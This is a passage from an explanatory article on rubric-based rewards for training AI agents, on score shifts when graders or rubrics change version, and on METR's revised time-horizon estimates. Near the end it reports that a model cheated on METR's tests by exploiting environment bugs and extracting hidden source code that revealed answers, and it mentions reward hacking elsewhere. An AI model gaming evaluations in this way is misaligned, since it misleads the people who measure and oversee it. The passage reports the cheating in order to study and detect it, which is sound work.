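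The third row is more informative, because those criteria also came from comparing attempts. ARBOR's lead of 1.0 to 2.7 points over that version suggests that testing criteria and keeping the good ones for longer helps. Some of the lead may come from questions on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. Those questions offer no contrast for writing new criteria, but the library can still score the attempts. The test has only 725 questions, which gives each average a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

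With the 8B model, ARBOR reduced the share of question groups with identical rewards from 40.7% to 23.4%. Random scores would also reduce this share, so the accuracy results are better evidence that the differences in reward are useful.

None of the ablations freezes the library partway through training, which would show whether it needs to keep changing. The closest test varies how many drafts must accumulate before merging. Performance dropped when the threshold rose from 16 to 32, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the criteria had fallen behind the policy. But a higher threshold also leaves the library empty for longer at the start, which may have caused the drop instead.

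The library seems to change quickly, since the most-used criterion scored 101 of the about 1,920 groups in a run of 60 steps with 32 questions each. ARBOR needs a language model to draft and merge criteria and to make every comparison, but it limits the number of comparisons by linking each attempt to only a few others. The training itself ran on eight H100 chips.

### Training the rubric writer as well

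The rubric writers in these systems don't learn from the results of their criteria. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the writer alongside the policy. Both use the same base model with separate sets of small trainable weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and a grader scores every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The writer earns more for rubrics that:

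- separate the answers;
- contain varied criteria;
- resemble a human-written rubric;
- help the policy revise its answers so that they score higher on the human-written rubric.

On HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, the 4B policy scored 20.80 after training with EvoRubrics and 15.82 after training with fixed human-written rubrics. The 8B policy scored 22.97 and 20.47, respectively. In an ablation with the 4B model, a frozen rubric writer did better than the fixed human-written rubrics but worse than a rubric writer that kept learning. These results support updating the rubrics, but each comes from a single training run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both training and evaluation.

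OnlineRubrics did less well when Ding and colleagues reran it on HealthBench. The 4B policy scored 5.92, far below the 15.82 with fixed rubrics and the 12.62 of the untrained model. The 8B policy scored 20.23, about the same as the 20.47 with fixed rubrics, and did slightly better than the fixed-rubric policy on three other benchmarks.

The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, so this isn't a neutral replication. They also used different base models from the original experiments and a learning rate four times as high. Still, the result at 4B is bad enough that a team shouldn't assume OnlineRubrics will improve on its fixed rubric until it has tested the method on its own model.

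### Changing only the training weights

POW3R is a more cautious alternative. It keeps the human-assigned weights as the evaluation target and changes only how much emphasis each criterion gets in training.

A hypothetical example shows the appeal and the risk of such a method. The calendar rubric has weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so an attempt that fails only on the closing message scores 0.9, and one that fails only on the date check scores 0.8. Suppose most attempts already include the date check, so the system raises the training weight of the closing message from 1 to 3. The first attempt now scores 0.75 (9/12) and the second about 0.83 (10/12). Training therefore favours the second attempt, although people still prefer the first.

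Giving messages more weight during training may be worthwhile for a while if the agent needs to improve them. If the extra weight stays too long, the agent may start to neglect the date check, and the evaluation score will show this because its weights haven't changed. Because changing weights adds no criteria, it can't introduce a spurious one or supply a missing one.

### Reading progress when the reward changes

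Changing the rubric doesn't disrupt a GRPO update as long as the system scores every attempt in a group on the same criteria. But it makes the average reward over time an unreliable measure of progress. If the system keeps removing criteria that every attempt meets and adding ones that many attempts fail, the reward can stay flat while the policy improves. The reward can also rise because the new criteria are easier than the old ones.

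The following numbers are invented:

| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward, changing criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Same training tasks, original criteria only | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Held-out tasks, fixed evaluation rubric | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The training reward shows no sign of the changes visible in the other two rows. The policy improved until step 200. After that, it kept improving on the original criteria for its training tasks but not for the held-out tasks, so the maintainer should check for overfitting or reward hacking before continuing.

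If the system saves every mark along with the criteria used, the second row takes no extra work. The third requires tasks that the policy doesn't train on and a rubric that the writer never sees. Rezaei and colleagues ran this kind of check ten times in each pass through the training data. If a team uses these scores to choose the best checkpoint, it should report the final result on another set of tasks, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high.

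Even within one project, the training reward can be a poor guide to benchmark performance. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores within a run, but the models with the highest rewards weren't always the best on the benchmarks. They suspect this happened because the training grader and criteria differed too much from those of the benchmarks.

A fixed evaluation rubric can favour padded answers too, so the maintainer still needs some comparisons without a rubric.

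### Blind spots that the writer shares with the policy

Methods that compare attempts can find only differences between them. If the user wanted the dentist's appointment permanently deleted and every attempt leaves it in the calendar's new trash folder, comparing the attempts won't reveal the mistake. A rubric writer that knows about the folder might still catch it, but the OnlineRubrics prompt instructs the writer not to use such knowledge. Search results could help if the agent's searches turn up a page about the folder. Otherwise, a person has to notice the app update and revise the rubric.

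The risk is probably greater when the writer and the policy start from the same model. Ding and colleagues warn that training them together may amplify shared biases. They also tested a version of EvoRubrics without human-written rubrics. Its 4B policy scored 18.85 on HealthBench Hard, well above the untrained model, but did worse than that model on the three other benchmarks. For example, the share of instruction-following requests for which it met every constraint fell from 47.8% to 34.5%. The policy trained on fixed human-written rubrics had similar losses, so the lack of human rubrics may not be the only cause.

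The Qwen3-8B version of DR Tulu is more encouraging because it kept most of the gain even though its rubric writer, grader and policy all came from one model. However, it started from search-based criteria, and the benchmarks used rubrics that people had written or checked. A team with neither would have less protection and be less likely to notice a problem.

As a low-effort precaution, people can read a random sample of the new criteria, reject those that no user would care about, and look for requirements that the writer never proposes. The exploitation rate is less useful here because it reveals grading mistakes, not spurious criteria.

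Most of these comparisons come from the methods' own developers, and in several the updated rubric had more criteria than the fixed one. A fairer test would save all the criteria added during one training run, remove duplicates, and train a second policy from the start with the complete list frozen. If the second policy did as well as the first on the fixed evaluation rubric, the benefit would have come from better criteria, and the team could reuse the frozen list in later runs. If it did worse, the timing of the updates would matter too.

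## Comparing scores across rubric and grader versions

Once a team has a new rubric, it usually wants to know whether its latest agent is better than the one before. Suppose the old calendar agent passed 62% of 1,000 test tasks under version 1 of the rubric, and the new agent passes 66% under version 2. The agent seems to have gained 4 points. But version 2 is stricter, because it also fails any attempt that empties the trash folder when the user didn't ask for that. The team therefore scores both agents under both versions:

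| Agent | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| New | 71% | 66% | −5 points |
| Gain | +9 points | +11 points | |

The 4-point figure mixes the effects of a better agent and a stricter rubric. The new agent scores 11 points higher than the old one under the new rubric, but switching to that rubric lowers the old agent's score by 7 points. The 4 points are the difference between these two numbers, so they aren't a gain on either scale.

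The gain is 9 points under version 1 and 11 under version 2 because the revision lowers the old agent's score more than the new agent's. Among the attempts that passed version 1, the old agent emptied the trash in 70 and the new agent in 50. Only version 2 penalizes this mistake, so only its gain includes the improvement, which adds 2 points. If the revision had lowered both agents' scores by the same amount, the two gains would be equal.

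The team should publish all four scores, with the rubric and grader version beside each. If it believes version 2 is closer to what users want, the 11-point gain is the main result. The 9-point gain is useful to readers who have followed the earlier results. An average of 10 would not be the gain under either rubric. The team should not conclude much from the difference between the gains, because 70 and 50 attempts out of 1,000 are slightly less than two standard errors apart. With 7 and 5 out of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance.

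Double scoring, which means scoring the same work under two versions, requires saved attempts that contain the evidence both versions need. For example, if the new rubric checks the trash folder but the old screenshots don't show it, the team has to run the old agent again, as XLANG Lab reran agents on its revised OSWorld tasks. If both the rubric and the grader changed, the team also needs to score the attempts with the old rubric and the new grader to tell how much of the change in scores comes from each.

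When the attempts behind an old result are gone and can't be rescored, the team can estimate the shift between versions on an anchor set and apply it to the old score. This is a simple form of linking, and it can be wrong for work that differs from the anchors. In the example, the shift estimated from the old agent's anchors is a drop of 7 points. Subtracting that from the new agent's 71% gives 64%, but its actual score under version 2 is 66%. Using anchors from several agents of different strength would make this error easier to notice.

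### Five grader upgrades under a fixed rubric

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, measured how far scores shift when the grader changes but the rubric doesn't. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the full data.

The study covers 2,377 student essays and 12 graders from four providers. All 12 graders marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each grader marked each of its essays three times under a fixed rubric. The Portuguese rubric has five parts worth up to 200 points each, for a total of 1,000.

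Sunkavalli was mainly interested in severity, or how far a grader's average lies above or below the average human score. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient grader gave 30 points more than people did and the harshest gave 189 fewer. Yet the graders' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing them by correlation would have shown little difference. On the English essays, the graders' averages spanned 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

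Five pairs of graders show what happens when a team upgrades. These comparisons use only the Portuguese essays:

| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

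To see how large a shift chance could produce, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of the differences between old and new scores many times. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the largest shifts produced this way. The real shifts also don't follow a pattern that a team could use to predict the next one. Sonnet became more lenient with one upgrade and much harsher with the next. All the graders ran on the same hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts along with changes in the models.

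Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the study's five comparisons. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, so that a team monitoring agreement would notice nothing. Quadratic weighted kappa fell by about 0.09 to 0.13 with the upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by about 0.12 to 0.17 with the upgrade to Nova 2 Lite. With the Opus upgrade, it fell by at most about 0.02, which a team could easily overlook.

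Sunkavalli also reworded the rubrics and checked whether the graders kept the same order from lenient to harsh. In Portuguese they mostly did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89, above the preset threshold of 0.8. In English the correlation was only 0.56. For 11 graders, that means about 3 of the 55 pairs swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 did in English. A correction measured with one wording may therefore be wrong after an edit that seems to preserve the meaning.

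Reorganising a rubric can have an even larger effect. In an exploratory test, the graders gave some of the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. Some graders became harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. By comparison, the 133-point drop from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 is 0.74 standard deviations.

The study has no Sonnet 4 marks for the English essays because the platform cut off access to the model after it had marked the Portuguese ones. A maintainer who plans to upgrade should score the anchor set with both graders while the old one is still available.

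### What an anchor set can detect and correct

After seeing these shifts, Sunkavalli tested how many anchor essays a team would need to notice them. The old and new graders score the same essays, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of essays)

With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. When the grader hadn't changed, it gave a false alarm 4 to 6% of the time. These rates come from repeatedly drawing small samples from the study's scores, not from monitoring scores while a provider updated a model.

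Twenty essays were too few to reliably detect the 19-point Opus shift. The standard deviation of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five pairs. Even at 47, 20 essays give a standard error of about 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error drops to 4.7 points and the same shift is about four standard errors. Sunkavalli also found that about 100 essays were enough. A maintainer should therefore decide how large a shift would matter before choosing the size of the anchor set.

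Monitoring the grader's agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point Sonnet shift 77% of the time. It also requires people to score the essays, and it doesn't show how far or in which direction to move the new scores.

In the next experiment, Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far each grader version's scores were from human scores on average, then subtracted the difference. Without this correction, a school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen a decline of 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. With it, the false decline averaged 0.1 points. The method should produce an average close to zero, so the spread is more informative. Corrections based on a single set of 100 essays left errors with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, and 95% of them were within 13 points.

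A team can estimate the shift between two versions from the paired differences alone, but it needs human scores to tell which version is closer to people's judgement.

Subtracting the offset left most of the error in individual scores. The root mean square error against human scores, averaged over the graders, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. Also adjusting the spread of the scores reduced it to 154, although the additional gain could be chance. Matching the whole distribution did worse, at 178, because 100 essays were too few to estimate it well. The graders still disagreed with people about which essays were better, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the essays.

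The remaining error matters most when people use a score to make a decision. With a pass mark of 600, and judged against the human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

A grader's offset can also depend on the quality of the work. In two of the four sets of English essays, every grader was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, compared with human raters. In a third set, the pattern was mostly reversed. A correction measured on weak work may be wrong for strong work, which is a problem for a team whose agents keep improving.

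These results come from a single-author preprint about essays. The monitoring and correction experiments were not part of the registered plan, and no outside party confirmed when Sunkavalli finalized that plan. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the people who assigned them. Unlike an essay grader, which has everything it needs in the essay, a grader of agents depends on which screenshots it sees.

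Twenty anchors are too few for agents, because a pass-or-fail verdict contains less information than a score out of 1,000. Suppose a new grader changes 8% of verdicts from pass to fail and 2% from fail to pass, which lowers the pass rate by 6 points. With 20 attempts, the standard error of that change is about 7 points, so the maintainer would usually miss it. With 200 attempts, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the maintainer would probably notice.

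### How educational testing rescores old work

Testing organisations have a similar problem when they use the same essay question in two years. If the average score rises, the students may have improved or the raters may have become more lenient. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), describes the usual check, called trend scoring. Raters in the second year also score a selection of answers from the first year. Because these answers are the same, a difference in their scores suggests that the scoring has changed. They note that the same issue arises when an organisation replaces one version of an automated scoring engine with another.

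The organisation has to choose which old answers to rescore. It can take equal numbers from each score level, follow the original distribution of scores, or mix the two. Taking equal numbers includes enough rare scores, but it can make an unchanged standard look as if it had drifted.

A constructed example with agents shows why. Of 1,000 old attempts, 800 are good and 200 are bad. The old grader judges each attempt correctly 90% of the time, so it passes 740 attempts and fails 260. The new grader is exactly as accurate, but its mistakes are independent of the old grader's. The maintainer picks 100 attempts that passed and 100 that failed as anchors:

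| Old verdict | Anchors | Really good, on average | Passed by the new grader, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 97 | 88 |
| Fail | 100 | 31 | 35 |

Both graders pass 74% of all 1,000 attempts, but on the anchors the pass rate rises from 50% with the old grader to about 61% with the new one, which makes the new grader look 11 points more lenient. The anchors include 31 good attempts that the old grader wrongly failed, and the new grader passes most of them. Because good attempts are common in this example, the anchors contain far more wrongly failed attempts than wrongly passed ones. If most attempts were bad, selecting anchors the same way would make the new grader look stricter.

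Choosing anchors in proportion to the old verdicts avoids the false shift in the average here. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend an analysis that works for any of the three selections, provided that raters scored some answers twice in the first year. For all the answers that first received a particular score, it compares the second scores from that year with the new scores from the later year. In the agent example, if the old grader's mistakes on a second run were independent of those on the first, it would pass about 88% of its earlier passes and 35% of its earlier failures. The new grader's rates are the same, so the analysis finds no shift.

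If the new grader instead passed 84% and 30%, the maintainer could weight the two differences by how common the old verdicts were:

0.74 × (84 − 88) + 0.26 × (30 − 35) = −4.3 points

In a large simulation, Donoghue and Sgammato found that this kind of analysis, done within score levels, was effective and the usual one was not. It detected real drift well and gave somewhat fewer false alarms than intended. The simulated scores came from a statistical model, so language-model graders may behave differently. For instance, a grader that repeats the same mistakes on every run would pass far fewer of its earlier failures on a second run than the 35% in the example. A maintainer should therefore measure those repeat rates instead of assuming them.

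The attempts that prompted a revision make even worse anchors, because they greatly exaggerate its effect on ordinary work.

### When the new rubric measures something else

Rescoring old work shows how much the scale has moved, but a team can convert old scores only if the two versions measure nearly the same thing. Adding the synchronisation criterion to the calendar rubric changes what it measures too much for this to work. Two attempts whose only fault under the original four criteria is the closing message both score 0.9. Under the new rubric, the attempt whose deletion survives synchronisation scores 14/15, or about 0.93, while the one whose event comes back scores 0.6. A formula based only on the old score would give both attempts the same new score, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

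To check whether a new rubric measures something different, a maintainer can group the anchor set's attempts by old score and see how much the new scores vary within each group. Some variation is normal because graders are inconsistent. But if the new scores vary much more than they do when the same grader repeats the marking, the new rubric probably measures something the old one didn't. Estimating the shift in scores separately for each agent and domain also helps. If a revision lowers one agent's score by 2 points and another's by 15, a single correction would be misleading for both.

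Donoghue and Sgammato describe how testing organisations respond when the scoring of a question has changed too much between occasions. They may treat it as two different questions, one for each occasion, or in extreme cases exclude it from the second occasion's results. A rubric maintainer can do something similar with criteria. If version 2 keeps the four original calendar criteria and adds synchronisation, the team can compare old and new agents on the four shared criteria and report synchronisation separately. This works only if the same grader marks the shared criteria for both sets of agents and interprets them the same way. If the two versions share few criteria, the team should start a new series of scores and not connect it to the old one.

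Double scoring still works in this situation. Each gain in the opening example compares two agents on a single scale, so both gains would be correct even if the two versions measured quite different things.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, revised some of its best-known results twice in early 2026. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Most of METR's tasks use automatic checks instead of rubrics, but comparing versions raises the same problem.

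In January, METR (2026) replaced its collection of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some descriptions were confusing and some checks were faulty or easy to exploit. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Among them were these four:

| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
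| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 in the table when both are measured on the old tasks, and about 61 times when both are measured on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's new value with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of about 40, which is not correct for either set of tasks. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones, although the two sets of models weren't identical.

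METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts this as a small change in what it is estimating. It couldn't score every model on both the old and new tasks, since some models were no longer publicly available and others needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools. The doubling time for its longest trend stayed at 196 days, but that trend combines estimates from the old tasks for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models.

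METR had also switched to new testing software, so it tested that change separately. On the new tasks, switching from the old software to the new changed GPT-4o's horizon from 6 minutes to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. Because these differences were small, METR could attribute most of the revision to the new tasks and random variation.

The correction in March concerned only the calculation. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

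P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that its software had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made the fitted curves shallower. For a strong model that solves most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made its horizon too long. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Since the mistake was in the curve fitting, METR could correct the values from existing results. The 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from January predates the correction, so it isn't strictly comparable with later values.

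A 20% correction is small compared with the uncertainty in any one estimate. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. But the penalty shifted the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction, so it could distort the trend even though each corrected value stayed inside its interval. So a maintainer shouldn't dismiss a version change just because each shift is smaller than the error bar.

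Other reasonable choices affect some models much more than others. Leaving out tasks with publicly available solutions usually changes a model's horizon by 5 to 10%, but it shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%, to just over 7 hours, so no single conversion factor could correct for that choice.

METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels the two task collections separately and lists the March correction in a dated log, so readers can check whether two values come from the same version.

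### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring rule can matter more than the choice of tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

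The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's attempts are the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts may look like a fair compromise, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. (OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

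Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is slightly shorter than Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Sol's 270 hours under the lenient rule shouldn't be compared with those 12 hours, because the two values come from different rules for scoring cheating. A fair comparison would require METR to rescore Opus 4.6's attempts under the lenient rule. Multiplying its horizon by 24 wouldn't work, because the effect of the rule depends on how often each model cheats and on which tasks.

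Horizons measured under the standard rule also depend on how well METR detects cheating. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. If detection improves, the measured horizon of a model that cheats could fall even though the model hasn't changed. A team that scores agents with a rubric would face the same problem after improving its checks for reward hacking. It should run the improved checks on the old agent's saved attempts before comparing that agent with the new one.

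In November, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which METR's researchers judge evaluations that models have designed. If the new time horizons depend on such tasks, they may partly measure a different ability, so rerunning older models would be safer than converting their earlier time horizons.
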